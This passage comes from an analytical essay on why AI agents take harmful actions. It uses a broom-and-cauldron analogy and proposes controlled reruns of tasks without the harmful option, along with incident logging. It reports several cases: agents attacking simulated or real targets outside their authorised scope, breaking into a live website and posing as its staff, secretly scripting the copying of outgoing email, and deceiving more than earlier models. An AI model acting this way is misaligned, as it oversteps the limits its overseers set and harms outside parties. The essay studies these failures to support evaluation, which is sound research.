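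This case is weaker evidence about why the decline happened. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, but press accounts give no rates. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause. The new model may have persisted longer and found options the previous one missed, or a change in training may have made it give less weight to permission.

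Tests of the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, show that the verdict can depend on the setting. OpenAI found that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI found the opposite in simulated cybersecurity tasks. Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated outsiders in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested in fewer runs.

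Both findings could be true. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off in AISI's simulation, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected the situation wasn't real. Completing an attack also takes skill, not only willingness. If two models attempted attacks equally often and one was four times as likely to succeed, it would complete four times as many. Evaluators should therefore count attempted attacks as well as completed ones.

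In some runs, Astra attacked targets that weren't on its list, even though AISI had told it that anything unlisted was out of scope. Sometimes it acknowledged in its reasoning that an action was outside the limits, then excused the action as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The second excuse treats a gap in the instructions as permission. U_broom has a similar gap because it includes no penalty for floods.

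### Later cases

In October 2026, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents the impossible task of obtaining the official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems from a real benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. The agents' instructions repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account in Russian, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for confidential information. Some returned to the live site after the researchers had moved the experiment to a copy. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

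The agents broke in and posed as Epoch AI's staff, or tried to, though nobody had told them to. But their order had no natural end, so the experiment is closer to Goethe's poem than to the talks. It suggests what an agent may do when ordered to continue no matter what, but it shows little about modest goals.

On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. An incomplete goal is a poor explanation for the scripts, because they would have served no obvious goal. OpenAI suspects they were a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, but isn't sure.

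### Run the task with fewer options

An incident shows that an agent took a harmful option. To show that having the option caused the harm, someone has to run the same agent on the same task without it. In the cauldron example, the owner would disconnect the hose and watch what the broom does next.

The hose can't flood the room once it is gone, so the absence of floods proves nothing by itself. The owner has to look at the cauldron:

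- **The broom fills it with buckets and keeps the floor dry.** The intended option was available all along, and the broom passed it over for the hose. This is the cauldron pattern.
- **The cauldron stays empty.** The hose may have been the broom's only way to score, so the task was too hard or impossible.
- **The floor gets wet anyway.** The broom may be clumsy, or it may have found another harmful route.

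The equivalent test for AISI's challenge would be to run Mythos 5 on a correctly worded version, first without internet access and then with it. The owner can test the other explanations separately by changing one thing at a time. The owner can repair the task, state the limit explicitly, turn the filters back on, or give the agent clear evidence that the people it deals with are real.

Each comparison needs enough runs to catch rare failures. If the broom floods the room in 2% of runs, a set of 20 runs will include no floods about two times in three. It takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

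Published incidents can't replace these runs, partly because people choose which ones to publish. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. Even a complete list wouldn't give a rate without the number of ordinary runs. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate what motives drove the most serious ones and how training and deployment produced those motives. Also logging each agent's tools and access would make the comparison easier to set up.

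AISI's simulation instead compared models of different ability on the same kind of task. This is useful for tracking what happens as capability grows, but the models' developers also trained them differently, so the jump from 6.3% to 29.2% can't be attributed to capability alone. A company could better isolate the effect of capability by testing successive versions from one training run, as Beigi and colleagues did with their coding model, and running each version with and without the extra access.
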